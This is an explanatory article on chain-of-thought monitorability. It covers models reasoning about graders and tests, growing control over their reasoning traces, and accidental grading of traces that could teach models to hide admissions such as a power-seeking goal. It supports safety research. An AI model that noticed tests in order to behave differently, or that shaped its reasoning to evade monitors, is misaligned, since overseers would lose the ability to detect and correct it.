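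Models also reason in their traces about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming". Such passages became slightly more common during Astra's training, by an amount that varied with the data. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort. In OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding tasks, the figures were 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol.

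Tetlock's accountable students thought about their listener too, but the experimenters had told them to expect one. Astra may have learned to consider graders because anticipating the grader's criteria helped it earn reward. If so, thinking about the audience would be part of the computation that outcome reward selects for. The measurements can't establish this, because a change in the count could reflect a change in how often the model thinks about graders or in how often it writes such thoughts down.

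### Control over the trace

Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning trace, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Overseers want it to be low. The results looked reassuring in March 2026, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* indicates. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of 10,000-character traces. GPT-5.2 Thinking, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake and then used it four more times.

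The same study found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced control more than tenfold during training. A plausible reason is that obeying an instruction to write strangely can only make a right answer less likely.

Astra reversed the trend within six months. Because longer traces are harder to control, OpenAI compared traces of similar length, and it found the increase in controllability in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. When GPT-5.5 was told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem, it spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey. Astra complied from the first word and got the right answer. Another example asked for the official known by a certain nickname, with the instruction to think about anything except the question. Astra's trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, but its answer was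 correct, so it recalled the name by some means other than those words.

To see whether such control makes models harder to monitor, *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares control with monitorability in 12 openly released models, using eight instructions and six of Guan and colleagues' tests. Control turned out to be several abilities. For example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.96 out of 1 for reasoning in Spanish but 0.00 for avoiding a given word. Models that were good at adding markers or changing style tended to be good at other tasks of that kind (average rank correlation 0.61), but they tended to rank slightly lower on the two omission tasks, avoiding a word and avoiding the first person (average −0.29).

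The relationship with monitorability depended on the kind of control. In the process test, which used physics questions, models that were better at adding text or changing style were easier to monitor (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74), but models that were better at leaving things out were harder to monitor (−0.55 for avoiding a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person). In a test about moral judgements, the correlations were positive for all eight instructions. Other tests showed little relationship.

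These numbers are only suggestive. With 12 models, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.59 or −0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports 48 correlations, so some could reach that by chance. All 12 models scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on the physics test, so small errors could change their ranking. The pattern at least makes sense, since leaving something out is closer to concealment than writing in capitals is. Astra also got better at following instructions to avoid certain words, so its improvement wasn't limited to style.

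The study also found that many failures began with the first word of the trace. Qwen3-32B, for instance, opened with "Okay" in nearly every case, even when the instruction ruled that out. Low scores may therefore understate a model's control over its trace, since a model that fails because of its usual opening word may still be able to alter what it writes later.

### What OpenAI infers about the causes

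OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning trace increased especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI measured this increase directly but is less certain about its cause. It is "fairly confident" that grading the traces created no significant pressure, and "quite confident" that changes in the network's design don't account for the increase. It also found that the increase coincided with a growing ability to work without a trace, but this doesn't show whether one led to the other.

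Fortune (2026) reports that Astra has a changed design that uses looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers more than once before the model writes its next token. Several safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

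In November 2026 OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* It examined two proxies for monitorability, how much a model can do without a reasoning trace and how well it can control its trace. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without a trace, and some changes in network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

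This is compatible with the September statement about design, which was about control, not the ability to work without a trace. The findings on reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile, because the training lowered control in the March study but could raise it in the November one. Reinforcement learning is probably too broad a category to have one effect. Rewarding a model for correct mathematics gives it no reason to obey instructions about its trace, but rewarding it for following every instruction in a long prompt might give it one.

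AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also concludes, from pre-release tests, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In its work on Astra, AISI measured abilities that could help a model avoid a monitor but made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, with 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks compared with 73 for Sol. However, the flags came from a monitor, so a model that was harder to monitor could receive fewer of them without behaving better.

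### Graders that read traces by mistake

OpenAI's confidence that nobody graded Astra's traces depends on knowing what every grader saw, and developers have been wrong about this before. OpenAI built a system to search its past training runs for such errors and found that graders had read the traces of some recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group that had seen OpenAI's account in draft, assesses the damage in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

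OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Giving graders the trace made no easily measured difference to their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on traces, nearly always in more samples than the mistake had affected, and the properties it examined did not change.

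Redwood mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news had added about releasing these models. Its remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose one in a thousand of the affected attempts mentions a goal of gaining power, and the grader marks down only those. The pressure would then fall on 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The average monitorability score would hardly move, but the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed admissions of this sort.

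Redwood suggests that even fifteen in a million could amount to more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject have used, because the training runs are enormous. Outsiders can't do the calculation properly, because OpenAI treats the size of its runs as commercially sensitive. Even in this scenario, a monitor would probably catch harmful acts that the model had to plan in writing, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had such a goal.

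Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases that the company disclosed. The largest exposed about 8% of traces to the reward calculation in the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training, and a miscommunication exposed some of Opus 4's. The 8% figure is the share of attempts in which the trace could have influenced the reward. It does not measure how large that influence was or whether the exposed traces were penalised.

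Comparing OpenAI's models gives a rough idea of how much such errors matter. Some of GPT-5.4 Thinking's traces were graded, and the model could control almost none of its traces. Astra can control many of its traces, apparently without significant grading. Grading is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in control. It could still have removed rare admissions from the traces, and tests of control would not detect their removal.

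In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI now calls preserving monitorability a core goal, and says it won't accept further losses beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Redwood Research cautions against assuming that a ban on grading traces is enough. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, which may pass on traces that are already hard to monitor. Rewards on answers can also alter traces that no grader reads. Redwood thinks either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading that occurred.
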